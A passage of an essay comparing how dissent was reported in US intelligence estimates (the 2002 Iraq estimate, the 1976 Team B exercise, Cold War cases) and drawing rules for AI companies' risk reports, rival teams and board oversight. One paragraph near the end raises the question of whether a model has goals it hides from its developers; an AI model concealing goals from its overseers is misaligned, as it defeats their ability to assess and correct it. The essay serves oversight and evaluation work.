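The printed dissents also understated the disagreement. An INR analyst told Senate staff that he had not accepted the claim about the drone. Asked why he had not joined the Air Force's dissent, he said it was probably because the process had moved so fast.

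### The President's summary

The National Intelligence Council's staff also prepared a one-page summary for President Bush. The White House and the CIA refused to give it to the Senate committee (UPI, 2004), and accounts of its contents conflict. A July 2004 news report archived by Global Policy Forum said, citing Senate staff notes, that the page left out the dissents. But the WMD Commission, which had wider access, quotes a passage from the page giving INR's judgement that the evidence "indicates, at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) quotes another line, saying that INR and Energy believed the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. Since both later accounts quote the page itself, it probably included the dissents.

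According to Waas, Bush read the page in front of George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. On October 7 Bush told the public that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes and other equipment "needed for gas centrifuges", and did not mention the disagreement. The following July Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, said that if there had been doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate, "those doubts were not communicated to the president".

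INR put its dissent in print, and its head, Carl Ford, also raised with senior officials the possibility that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and the dissenters' boss, mentioned the dispute over the tubes in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003. Rice later explained his caveat by saying that his department's intelligence arm "happened to hold that view". A dissent may reach more people when a powerful official feels some responsibility for it.

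### The public white paper

The CIA published its white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, on October 4, 2002. Officials had begun it in May for a White House committee and later added an edited copy of the estimate's key judgements. The table tracks the three dissents from one document to the next.

| Dissent | Classified key judgements | President's summary | Public white paper |
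|---|---|---|---|
| INR on the nuclear programme | Reference in the opening paragraph, full statement at the end | Included, according to the WMD Commission | Only the words "most analysts" |
| Energy and INR on the tubes | Energy's view in brackets, INR's reasons at the end | Both agencies named, according to Waas | "Some" specialists disagreed, with no agency named |
| Air Force on the drone | Separate note with a reason | Not known | Only the words "most analysts" |

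The editors also removed "we judge" and "we assess" from several sentences, which turned estimates into statements of fact. They cut an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. They added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the US homeland, but left out the classified text's explanation that it would probably do so only if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge.

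The official in charge told Senate staff that he had avoided "we" as a matter of style, because the paper might appear without a named author. That may well be true, but he could have kept the uncertainty without using "we". The committee found that a 1998 white paper had used the word only once and still said that Iraq "probably" or "apparently" had certain capabilities.

Officials gave a better reason for not naming the agencies that dissented. They said Iraq could use the rocket explanation as a cover story if it learned that US analysts found it believable. But the white paper already told readers that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. That gave Iraq most of the cover story without telling Americans that the doubters included the government's nuclear experts.

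The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), the government released the classified key judgements only in July 2003, four months after the invasion. Classified reports also left out dissents. For example, Kerr (2004) notes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the CIA's analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration omitted INR's view.

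### How many legislators read it

Members of Congress could read the full estimate, which ran to more than 90 pages, in two guarded vaults on Capitol Hill. A Washington Post report carried by OODA Loop (2004) said that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. In a 2007 survey reported in The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read all of it before the vote, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that 22 is too high, because by 2007 it was embarrassing to admit not having read it. The Intelligence Committee said it had no record of who had read the estimate.

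These figures are weaker evidence about dissent than they seem, because all three dissents listed in the table also appeared in the five-page summary. Legislators who read only the summary missed INR's remark about African uranium and an admission on page 13 that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. But if they read the summary to the end, they saw the main objections.

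The senators who read the whole estimate disagreed about it. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, found it "pocked with dissent" and said it had led him to vote against the war. Joe Biden said he had read it too, and he voted in favour. Pat Roberts said the estimate was why he had believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. These accounts don't show how much difference reading it made, because senators who already had doubts had more reason to go to the vault to read it.

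### What the inspectors found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. It concluded that the tubes were for rockets and the small drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

The dissenters had therefore been more accurate than the majority, though they also made errors. The Air Force was right about the drones, and Energy was right about the tubes but wrong about the nuclear programme. INR came closest on the programme, although even the "limited effort" it described probably overstated what Iraq was doing. The WMD Commission called the dissents "at least somewhat closer to the truth".

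No agency printed a dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Survey Group found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The biological claim relied heavily on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. By late January 2003, a division of the CIA's clandestine service had spent months pointing out his flaws as a source. But only whole agencies could dissent, and the CIA supported the claim. Readers of the estimate saw disagreement about tubes and drones but none about biological weapons, so the printed dissents may have made the undisputed claims look more reliable.

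### Whether the readers or the document failed

Defenders of the procedure can point out that it worked as intended. The dissenters stated their views, mostly with reasons, in the part of the document that busy people read. One Energy analyst told Senate staff that the department "got our position in there" and that the result was fair. When reporters asked about the President's page, a senior intelligence official replied, "We expect people to read beyond one page." On this view, the fault lies with legislators who did not read the document and officials who read it but told the public only one side. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the Senate committee concluded in 2008 that the intelligence available at the time had not supported several of the administration's claims about Iraqi weapons.

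Critics reply that a procedure should allow for how people read. An INR analyst told Senate staff that many readers never get past the key judgements. The WMD Commission complained about the length of the estimate, which was almost twice the average. It added that the phrase "most agencies believe" can hide that the dissenters know more about the subject.

Each side is right about different readers. The President's one-page summary probably included the dissent on the tubes, and a different layout would not have made him repeat it in a speech. The public could not have noticed the Air Force's objection, because the white paper's editors had removed it. Legislators are the hardest case, because the document was awkward to read and many of them made little effort to read it.

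Some readers may also have noticed the dissents and reasonably decided they did not matter much. INR agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, and nobody disputed that he had chemical and biological weapons. A senator who thought those weapons justified a war could have accepted every printed dissent and still voted for it. The vote is therefore a poor measure of whether readers noticed the dissents.

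### Rules for an AI risk report

Keeping each dissent and its chief reason beside the disputed conclusion in every version would have preserved all three objections in the white paper. At an AI company, that should include the one-page brief for directors. The Iraq estimate suggests four more rules for risk reports:

- The dissenters approve the wording of their own view each time someone shortens it.
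- The report names the dissenting team and its speciality, and says how many people in the majority analysed the evidence themselves.
- Reviewers record what they think of each main piece of evidence as well as the conclusion.
- Editors may cut detail but not expressions of doubt. Anthropic's public sentence about a "factor of 2" in August 2026 would have failed this test.

Recording reviewers' opinions on each piece of evidence shows when they agree for incompatible reasons, as Energy and the CIA did. Suppose three reviewers consider whether a model has crossed a threshold. The first is persuaded by a coding test but distrusts the staff survey, the second is persuaded by the survey but distrusts the test, and the third distrusts both. A company could truthfully report that two of the three think the model has crossed the threshold, even though two distrust the test and two distrust the survey.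 A director who saw only that report would think the case was stronger than it is.

The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the classified key judgements and underlines the words missing from the public version, so a reader can see in a few minutes what the editors took out, including any expressions of doubt. An AI company could give its board a copy of a risk report marked up in the same way before publishing it, while the directors can still object.

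### How to tell whether overseers act on dissent

A board that reads a dissent and still approves a release may have made a good decision. Questioning the dissenters, ordering a test they had suggested, or explaining in writing why it was going ahead would be better evidence that the board took notice than the decision itself.

An obvious test in 2002 was to compare the tubes with the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested getting those specifications, but the agency refused in early September because it was already confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. Any official or senator who had read the Energy Department's bracketed sentence could have asked for the same comparison.

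Regulators and company boards could record who opened each version of a risk report and what they asked afterwards. They should be careful when comparing reports with and without dissents, because dissents are more common in close cases, where directors would ask more questions anyway.

An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could give directors and legislative staff the same fictional risk report. A randomly chosen half would see the dissent beside the conclusion, and the rest would see it in an annex. Each person would say what they wanted to know before approving the release, and a week later would try to describe the disagreement. If the first group asked more about the disputed evidence and remembered the disagreement better, companies would have good reason to print dissents beside the conclusions they dispute. If hardly anyone in either group noticed the dissent, someone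 would have to raise the objection with the overseers in person, as Ford did for INR.

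## Whether a rival team improves the judgement: the Team B exercise of 1976

No agency dissented in 2002 from the claim that Iraq had biological weapons. Outsiders might have dissented, because they need not share the assumptions behind the official estimate. This is the main hope behind competitive analysis, in which two groups judge the same evidence separately and then confront each other. The US government tried it in 1976 on its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. It has since declassified most of the records, and enough time has passed to check many of both sides' forecasts.

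### How the exercise began

The official estimates had been badly wrong in both directions. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, reports that in December 1957 the agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 for mid-1970, and it had 1,371.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought the estimates were still too low. Source notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* show that the board's chairman, George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter on August 8, 1975. Anderson wanted the National Security Council to conduct a competitive analysis. Henry Kissinger had told Ford that morning that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit",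 but agreed that the estimates could be better.

Colby, still director of central intelligence, put the board off. With the backing of all the agency heads, he proposed that it examine an estimate already under way before deciding what to do. Three board members, including the physicist Edward Teller, found weaknesses in that estimate, and in April 1976 the board asked again. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. George Carver, a senior CIA official, drafted the letter in which the board would set out the ground rules. Bush approved sending the draft to the board, writing "let her fly!! OK" on Carver's note asking permission.

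In *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, a 1993 newspaper article, Cahn attributes the change of mind to election-year politics, because Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party. Cahn had been an arms control official under President Carter and is a firm critic of the exercise. Politics may well have contributed, but the board had first complained a year earlier, and it had good reason to, because the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low.

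### The three panels

Bush's representatives ran the exercise, and board members helped to choose the participants. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" has come to mean the objectives panel, which attracted nearly all the publicity.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel. Its other members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency, and Daniel Graham, the general who had once suggested printing artificial dissents in unanimous estimates. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organisers deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. They asked the panel whether "a good case could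 be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested and, if so, why the estimates had gone wrong. They did not ask whether there was an equally good case that Soviet aims were less threatening.

The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) contains notes of several meetings, including one on August 18 at which the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. They had not yet heard from the outside experts they planned to consult in mid-September. They had twelve weeks at most, and some could spare only a day or two a week. In their report, they conceded that this was too little time and that the work had flaws as a result.

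Several members had studied Soviet forces for years and, unsurprisingly, arrived with criticisms. But if a panel agrees on the estimate's main faults at its first meeting, its final report is weak evidence that the classified data revealed those faults.

At a joint meeting on September 9, Roland Herbst said that the accuracy panel thought the official estimate underrated Soviet guidance instruments, although the panel had no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. Jim Drake, of the air-defence panel, thought Soviet defences could stop all but perhaps 10 or 15% of the American bomber force. He and his colleague Charles Lerch complained that they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

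### The confrontations and the leaks

The agencies had already started their regular 1976 estimate, which covered far more than the panels' questions. The two sides worked separately until the panels had first drafts, then met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found the technical sessions the most rewarding, with "mutual give-and-take" and a constructive contribution from both technical panels.

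The objectives panel and the agencies had much less success. They exchanged some useful technical criticism but hardly changed each other's minds on the larger question of what Soviet leaders wanted. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate people who were famous and argued well, and an analyst who lost an argument to Nitze might still have been right.

The objectives panel also departed from its assignment. The board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort criticising far older estimates. This made it harder for readers to compare the two sides' views on the same question.

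Both Bush and the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had told participants to keep the exercise out of the press. Details leaked anyway, most prominently in the New York Times on December 26, 1976. The committee could not establish who had leaked them. It rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

The notes of a Team B meeting on December 2 show that its members wanted a wider audience. The CIA had refused to declassify their report, so Pipes suggested publishing articles that left out the secret material. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team. None of this shows that a member leaked anything. But three members, Pipes, Nitze and William Van Cleave, also helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, which was campaigning publicly about the same Soviet threat. Their classified work and their political campaign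 supported each other, regardless of who spoke to the newspapers.

### What the senators concluded

The committee thought it was legitimate to ask outsiders to review the estimates, but it objected that the organisers had drawn the objectives panel from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It wanted outside reviews to continue, with more representative panels and closer supervision. It did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

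Gary Hart, one of three senators who added separate views, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the military services already helped write the estimates and could dissent from them. He thought the exercise had intimidated people with more balanced views.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He argued that the board wanted to know why the estimates had been too low, so it made sense to ask people who had thought them too low. Likewise, a 1962 panel on the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles, would sensibly have consisted of people who had doubted the gap. He added that anyone who dislikes a panel's findings will call it unrepresentative. The fair test, he wrote, was how well each line of argument had predicted and explained events.

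Malcolm Wallop went further, arguing that the committee could not assess the quality of an estimate while refusing to consider whether it was true. He wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could, and "more confrontation of opposing points of view on the basis of evidence".

Wallop was right that accuracy is the main test. The committee could not have applied it properly in 1978, because most of the forecasts were about the 1980s.

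### The record, claim by claim

The table uses Team B's report for its claims and mainly Garthoff for the rest.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Official estimates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, able to attack the United States | The CIA thought it was mainly for targets in Europe and Asia | 235 in 1984, deployed mainly as the CIA had expected |
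| Missile accuracy | New missiles more accurate than the agencies thought | Too low in the early 1970s, too high from 1977 to 1980 | Agencies revised their figures downwards in 1983 |
| Finding US submarines without sonar | The Soviets might already have a working system | Little chance of success within ten years | No such threat appeared |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviets could quickly give the SS-20 the range to reach the United States | The related SS-16 programme would stay small | They deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
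| Military spending | Civilian needs did not limit it and were unlikely to | Level far too low until 1976; growth then put at 4 to 5% a year | Growth of about 2% a year from 1976 |
| Winning a nuclear war | Leaders seemed to think they could fight and win one | They sought an advantage if war came; agencies disagreed about whether they thought winning feasible | No evidence that they believed they could win |

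Team B's forecast for the Backfire was more than double the real number, though that error alone does not show how well the agencies forecast production. The two sides also disagreed about the bomber's range. Team B reported that most agencies credited it with a radius of about 2,800 nautical miles without refuelling, while a recent CIA study put it at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B thought the disagreement mattered little because the aircraft could refuel in the air. That was a reasonable point about what the bomber could do, but weaker evidence of how the Soviets intended to use it.

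Team B's argument about submarines was worse. Team B knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without listening for them, and found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that nobody had noticed. But failing to find a system can't make it more likely to exist. Suppose Team B had initially put the chance of a secret system at 20%, and thought American surveillance would miss a real one half the time. After a search found nothing, it should have lowered the chance to about 11%. If surveillance would have missed every such system, the chance should have stayed at 20%.

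Team B had a fair complaint about the official wording. The agencies knew little about much of this Soviet research, so a confident ten-year forecast needed more support than they gave it. The panel was entitled to say that the chance of a breakthrough was not zero, but it went further.

Team B was right that the agencies had underestimated the Soviet military budget. New evidence, including an account from someone who had seen the 1970 budget, showed that the agencies' figures for that year should have been twice as high. But the CIA had published a correction in May 1976, three months before Team B first met. Team B was wrong about future spending, because Soviet leaders had just slowed its growth and would not speed it up again for nine years. The official estimates also missed the slowdown. Over seven years, growth of 4.5% a year adds about 36% to a budget, while growth of 2% a year adds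 about 15%.

The claims about Soviet beliefs are harder to score. Garthoff accepts that the argument is not fully settled, but finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war. Interviews with former Soviet officials, which the National Security Archive published in 2009, broadly support him. They describe a military that planned for nuclear war in detail and political leaders who dreaded it.

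Team B's gravest warning was that within ten years the Soviets "may well expect to achieve" enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons. This doesn't strictly refute the warning, which was about what Soviet leaders might expect rather than what they would do. The Rumsfeld Commission's warning was hard to refute for a similar reason.

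The agencies' later record was poor too. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the low end of their range for Soviet warheads was above the real number. From 1974 to 1986 they overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. They forecast a new heavy bomber for 1978 that arrived in 1988. So Team B was urging the agencies to raise their estimates when many of their forecasts were already becoming too high. One participant at the September 9 meeting, whose name the CIA has removed, said that periods of underestimation tended to follow periods of overestimation, but did not add that the pattern could reverse again.

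### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders can point to the 1960s, when the agencies underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force year after year, partly because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. According to Wallop, the agencies first predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the American number, then that they would not greatly exceed it, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. An organisation that makes the same kind of mistake for years probably needs help from people who don't share its assumptions.

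Pipes and his colleagues also offered an explanation, "mirror-imaging". They thought American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, as Americans did, and wanted to move money from weapons to consumer goods. The analysts relied on satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which showed what the Soviet Union was building but not why. They then attributed American motives to Soviet leaders, usually without saying so. Team B thought the analysts should have paid more attention to what Soviet officers and officials wrote for each other.

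The intelligence agencies' staff largely accepted this criticism. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal review, checked estimates going back to 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. The review found that Soviet planners had considered deterrence through assured destruction under Nikita Khrushchev but had dropped it in the mid-1960s. Analysts could have learned this from documents they already had. The reviewers also agreed that the estimates often compared American and Soviet forces without showing the analysis behind the comparison. They found reasonable support in about half the cases they checked.

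However, a critic can be right about why an estimate is weak and still offer a worse one. The reviewers were not persuaded by Team B's alternative, calling it "asserted, not documented". They also rejected the charge that analysts had shaded their conclusions to suit policy, and thought the low missile forecasts had come from reasonable inferences that turned out to be wrong.

Supporters still value the exercise. The National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted extracts from the report in March 2025, says it changed how the CIA judged the Soviet threat and that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes. Garthoff thinks the direct effect on the estimates was small. He says new evidence caused later estimates to move towards Team B on specific weapons. For example, the agencies raised their figures for missile accuracy after seeing Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978.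 The internal review records one improvement in procedure. Early in 1977 the director's office told the advisory board that future estimates would label comparisons of American and Soviet forces and explain their basis.

The last defence is that overestimating a nuclear threat is the safer mistake. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary for most of the 1980s, said of worst-case analysis, "You can't afford to be wrong." But that is an argument about how much to spend on defence once analysts have estimated the threat. If analysts add a safety margin to the estimate and officials add another to the budget, they count the same caution twice. Overestimates also have costs, and Cahn blames this one for helping to justify a trillion-dollar military build-up.

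### Whether the technical panels did better

The Senate committee praised the technical panels for how they worked, not for being right. Later evidence suggests that they, like the objectives panel, overestimated the Soviet threat. Garthoff says that Team B overestimated the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. Herbst's panel had no data on the guidance of either missile. Cahn quotes a study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that American officials had overestimated the number and effectiveness of Soviet air defences between 1972 and 1991. If so, the air-defence panel's fears for American bombers were probably exaggerated.

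The technical panels therefore argued more usefully, but it isn't clear that they estimated better. Two groups of specialists can criticise each other well, each concede a few points, and still both be wrong because neither has the crucial measurement.

The narrowness of their questions probably explains much of why the sessions went differently. An engineer who claims that a guidance system is accurate to within a certain distance has to say which instrument makes it so, and another engineer can then respond to the claim about that instrument. Someone who claims that Soviet leaders want world domination can cite almost any Soviet action in support. Team B took even Soviet caution as a sign that the leaders were waiting until they were stronger.

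The choice of members explains less than the committee implied, because board members helped to choose all three panels and the September notes suggest that the technical panels also took a gloomy view. One-sided members seem to have done less harm on subjects where their opponents had something definite to dispute.

### What an AI company should do differently

The advisory board disliked the estimates, demanded the exercise and helped choose who would carry it out. At an AI company, anyone on the board or the safety staff who thinks an official judgement is wrong should be able to request a rival team, as should an executive who thinks the safety staff exaggerate, but someone else should choose its members. The team can include people known to disagree with the judgement, as Moynihan wanted, as long as it also includes people who expect to agree with it.

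The wording of the task needs as much care. A team asked "Can a good case be made that this model has crossed the threshold?" will nearly always say yes, because clever people can usually make a good case for something. Asking "What is the chance that it has?" leaves the team free to agree with the company.

A narrow question is better still. In August 2026, a rival team at Anthropic could have asked how much faster the company's models had improved since a given date, on a named measure, and how much of that speed-up would have happened with the same staff and computing power but no help from AI. The second part is difficult, but each side could at least show its calculation. This would have been more useful than arguing for weeks about whether AI was transforming research.

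Some important questions will stay broad. Whether a model has goals it hides from its developers is closer to the question about Soviet objectives than to the one about missile guidance. Assessors have to infer motives from behaviour, and might repeat Team B's mistake with the submarines by treating a failure to find deception as a sign that the model is good at hiding it. They could also fall into a kind of mirror-imaging by assuming that a model means what a person would mean by the same words. For questions like these, a company should use several assessors with different views and ask each to say beforehand what finding would change their mind.

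The probabilities that both sides write down before they meet should cover events that someone can check, as well as the threshold itself. For example, each side could estimate the chance that the company's next model will pass a particular test by March, or that a team working without AI will take more than twice as long as a team using it to finish a sample of projects. Both sides should give their figures again after the meeting. Otherwise nobody will know whether the confrontation changed their estimates or made them more accurate.

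The people who face the rival team should include the analysts who know the evidence best and someone senior enough to stand up to well-known opponents. The two sides could exchange written arguments before they meet, so that a quick speaker has less of an advantage. The company should agree in advance to publish a summary of both views, which would give people less to gain from leaking one of them.

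Team B proposed a check that would take very little work. Each major estimate would carry an annex reviewing how the estimates of the past two to ten years had turned out, written by analysts who had not worked on those earlier estimates. An AI company could do this in every risk report, though it would have to look back over months rather than years. Readers could then see whether its forecasts tended to be too high or too low before deciding how far to trust the new ones.

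### A trial that would settle it

The 1976 exercise can't show whether rival teams improve estimates, because nobody knows what the agencies would have written without one. A proper trial would need many questions with clear answers, such as what score a new model will get on a named test or when it will first complete a certain task. Researchers would assign each question at random to one of three groups. In the first, the company's own team would answer after its usual review. In the second, the same team would get extra people and time. In the third, those extra people and time would go to a rival team, which would make its own estimate and challenge the company's. Without the second group, a rival team might look useful only because more people had worked on the problem.

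In all three groups the company's team would give a probability before the review and another after it. The researchers would then score each probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a team that said 70% scores 0.09 and a team that said 90% scores 0.01. Rival teams would have proved useful if they improved the company's scores more than the extra staff did.

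The trial would have to be large. If the improvement in scores typically varies by about 0.2 between questions, the researchers would need about 250 questions per group to have a good chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.05. They would need more if many of the questions were about the same model, because one surprise could affect dozens of answers. A single company that publishes a risk report every few months could not supply enough questions from its main conclusions. Several companies together could supply enough by using smaller forecasts, and METR or another outside evaluator could keep the scores.

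The researchers could also vary the rival teams, drawing some only from people who expect rapid progress, some only from sceptics, and some from both. That would test the Senate committee's belief that a team with one outlook is less useful than a mixed one. Moynihan might have been right that the mix makes little difference, provided the official authors have to answer the team.

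## How often dissenters have been right

An overseer could also use scored forecasts to decide how much weight to give a dissent. Including dissenters' views makes sound judgements look shaky if the dissenters are nearly always wrong, but leaving them out makes readers too confident if they are often right.

A dissent can be worth reporting even if dissenters are usually wrong. Dissent is informative if it is more common when the official judgement is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a company's unanimous judgements are wrong 5% of the time and its disputed ones 30% of the time. The dissenters are then wrong in 70% of disputes, but a director who hears of a dispute should still consider an error six times as likely as when everyone agrees.

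### Soviet missiles around 1960

The "missile gap" estimates included a dissent that was badly wrong. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its intercontinental missile for a long stretch. Garthoff reports that the CIA, the Army and the Navy took the pause as a sign of technical trouble. The Air Force dissented because it thought the Soviets had solved their problems and were already deploying the missile.

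In June 1961 the official US estimate was that the Soviet Union could have up to 400 missiles by mid-1964, while the Air Force estimated up to 1,150 by mid-1965. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 in those years, so the official upper figure was about twice the actual number and the Air Force's was five and a half times. The Army and Navy had consistently given lower figures than the CIA and were closest. A reader told only that "some military agencies disagree" would not have known whether to raise or lower the official number.

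The Air Force also dissented about Soviet intentions. In December 1960 it warned of "a very critical twenty-four month period" in which Soviet leaders might press their advantage. A crisis over Cuba came within that period, but it arose from Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union backed down.

### Cuba, September 1962

One famous dissent during the same crisis was right. In late August 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed new Soviet air-defence missile sites in Cuba. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, doubted that the Soviets would go to such expense just to defend the island. He thought they meant to protect something more valuable, probably nuclear missiles that could reach the United States.

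Few of McCone's analysts agreed. The Soviet Union had given the same air-defence missiles to other friendly countries and, as far as the analysts knew, had never stationed nuclear missiles abroad. They also thought Nikita Khrushchev would consider the risk too great. Their special estimate of September 19 judged the deployment unlikely. McCone sent cables from his honeymoon in France urging them to take the possibility more seriously. The estimate was officially his, but he did not order them to change it. On October 14 a U-2 photographed the missiles.

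Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates office, later argued that Khrushchev had made a blunder nobody could have been expected to predict. He had a point, since an estimate that something is unlikely isn't refuted when it happens once. But McCone's argument was also a reason for the United States to look harder, and in September officials had restricted U-2 flights over Cuba for fear of losing an aircraft. Even a 20% chance of finding missiles would have justified more flights.

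Despite this success, McCone was not a reliable guide. A few months later he sent back a draft estimate on South Vietnam because he thought it too gloomy. The draft was closer to the truth than the version the agencies issued in April 1963, which said that Communist progress had been blunted and that the situation was improving.

### Vietnam, 1967

By 1967 the CIA and the US military command in Saigon disagreed about the size of the enemy force in Vietnam. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst working from captured documents, thought the command was leaving out large numbers of guerrillas and part-time militia. CIA analysts put the total near 500,000, while the command insisted on about 300,000. The command had a respectable argument that poorly armed villagers did not belong in a count of military forces. But its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, also warned in a cable that August that reporters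 would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher total.

George Carver, who later helped to arrange the Team B exercise, went to Saigon in September to settle the matter for the CIA and accepted figures close to the command's. The November estimate gave no number for the militia and listed the political organisers separately. Neither side printed a dissent, so readers could see that the total left out the militia but not that the CIA's own analysts had wanted to include them.

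Less than three months later, Communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. The CIA then went back to arguing for much higher totals. Historians still disagree about how many of the militia fought and whether they belonged in the count, so it is hard to judge how accurate Adams's figure was. But the bargain hid a difference of roughly 200,000 people from readers who were running the war.

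### Why famous cases do not give a rate

Garthoff describes two earlier disputes in which the number of dissenters was a poor guide to which side was right. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet Union to attack. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and two months later the CIA gave way under pressure. Garthoff considers the CIA's original judgement sensible. In August 1951 the director of naval intelligence dissented alone, arguing that the Soviets were unlikely to choose a general war in 1952. Five months later the agencies reached a similar conclusion.

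With the Air Force's two dissents and the low missile counts from the Army and Navy, that makes five disagreements, and the dissenters were right or closer in two. But the Air Force repeated its dissent about Soviet intentions in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. Counting that dissent 20 times instead of once would lower the dissenters' success rate from 40% to 8%. Adding later cases would not settle the rate either, because the Iraq dissenters of 2002 did better than the majority and Team B mostly did worse than the agencies.

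Historians also tend to write about disputes that mattered or ended dramatically. A fair count would cover a complete series of declassified estimates, include every dissent, and treat repeats of the same argument as one. People who did not know which agency had held which view would judge the outcomes. They would also score the unanimous estimates, to show whether disputed judgements were wrong more often than unanimous ones. The CIA's estimates office has reviewed its own work before, in about 1958, when Abbott Smith, the deputy chairman of its board, wrote a critical review of seven years of estimates on the Soviet Union. Even a thorough count would miss disputes like the one in 1967, where the two sides settled on a number and no dissent appeared.

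### How well technical staff judge AI's help

Intelligence agencies have decades of outcomes to examine, but the record for people who judge AI systems is much shorter. Most of it covers how much AI speeds up their own work.

The best-known test, now dated, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It studied 16 programmers working on 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The researchers also offered to pay 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, for accurate predictions of the result. On average, the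 experts predicted a 38% cut.

The programmers were wrong about whether AI saved them time overall, but they were much better at comparing tasks. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6. They could also tell where AI would be more useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. If AI company staff are similar, a board can trust them more when they say a new model is better than the last one than when they say it has or has not doubled the pace of research.

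The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models speed developers up materially but that this type of trial has become unreliable.

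With trials failing, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished speed from value. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of two days works much faster, but adds little value if the chart hardly matters. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. A company will therefore probably get a higher number if it asks workers about speed than if it asks the same workers about value.

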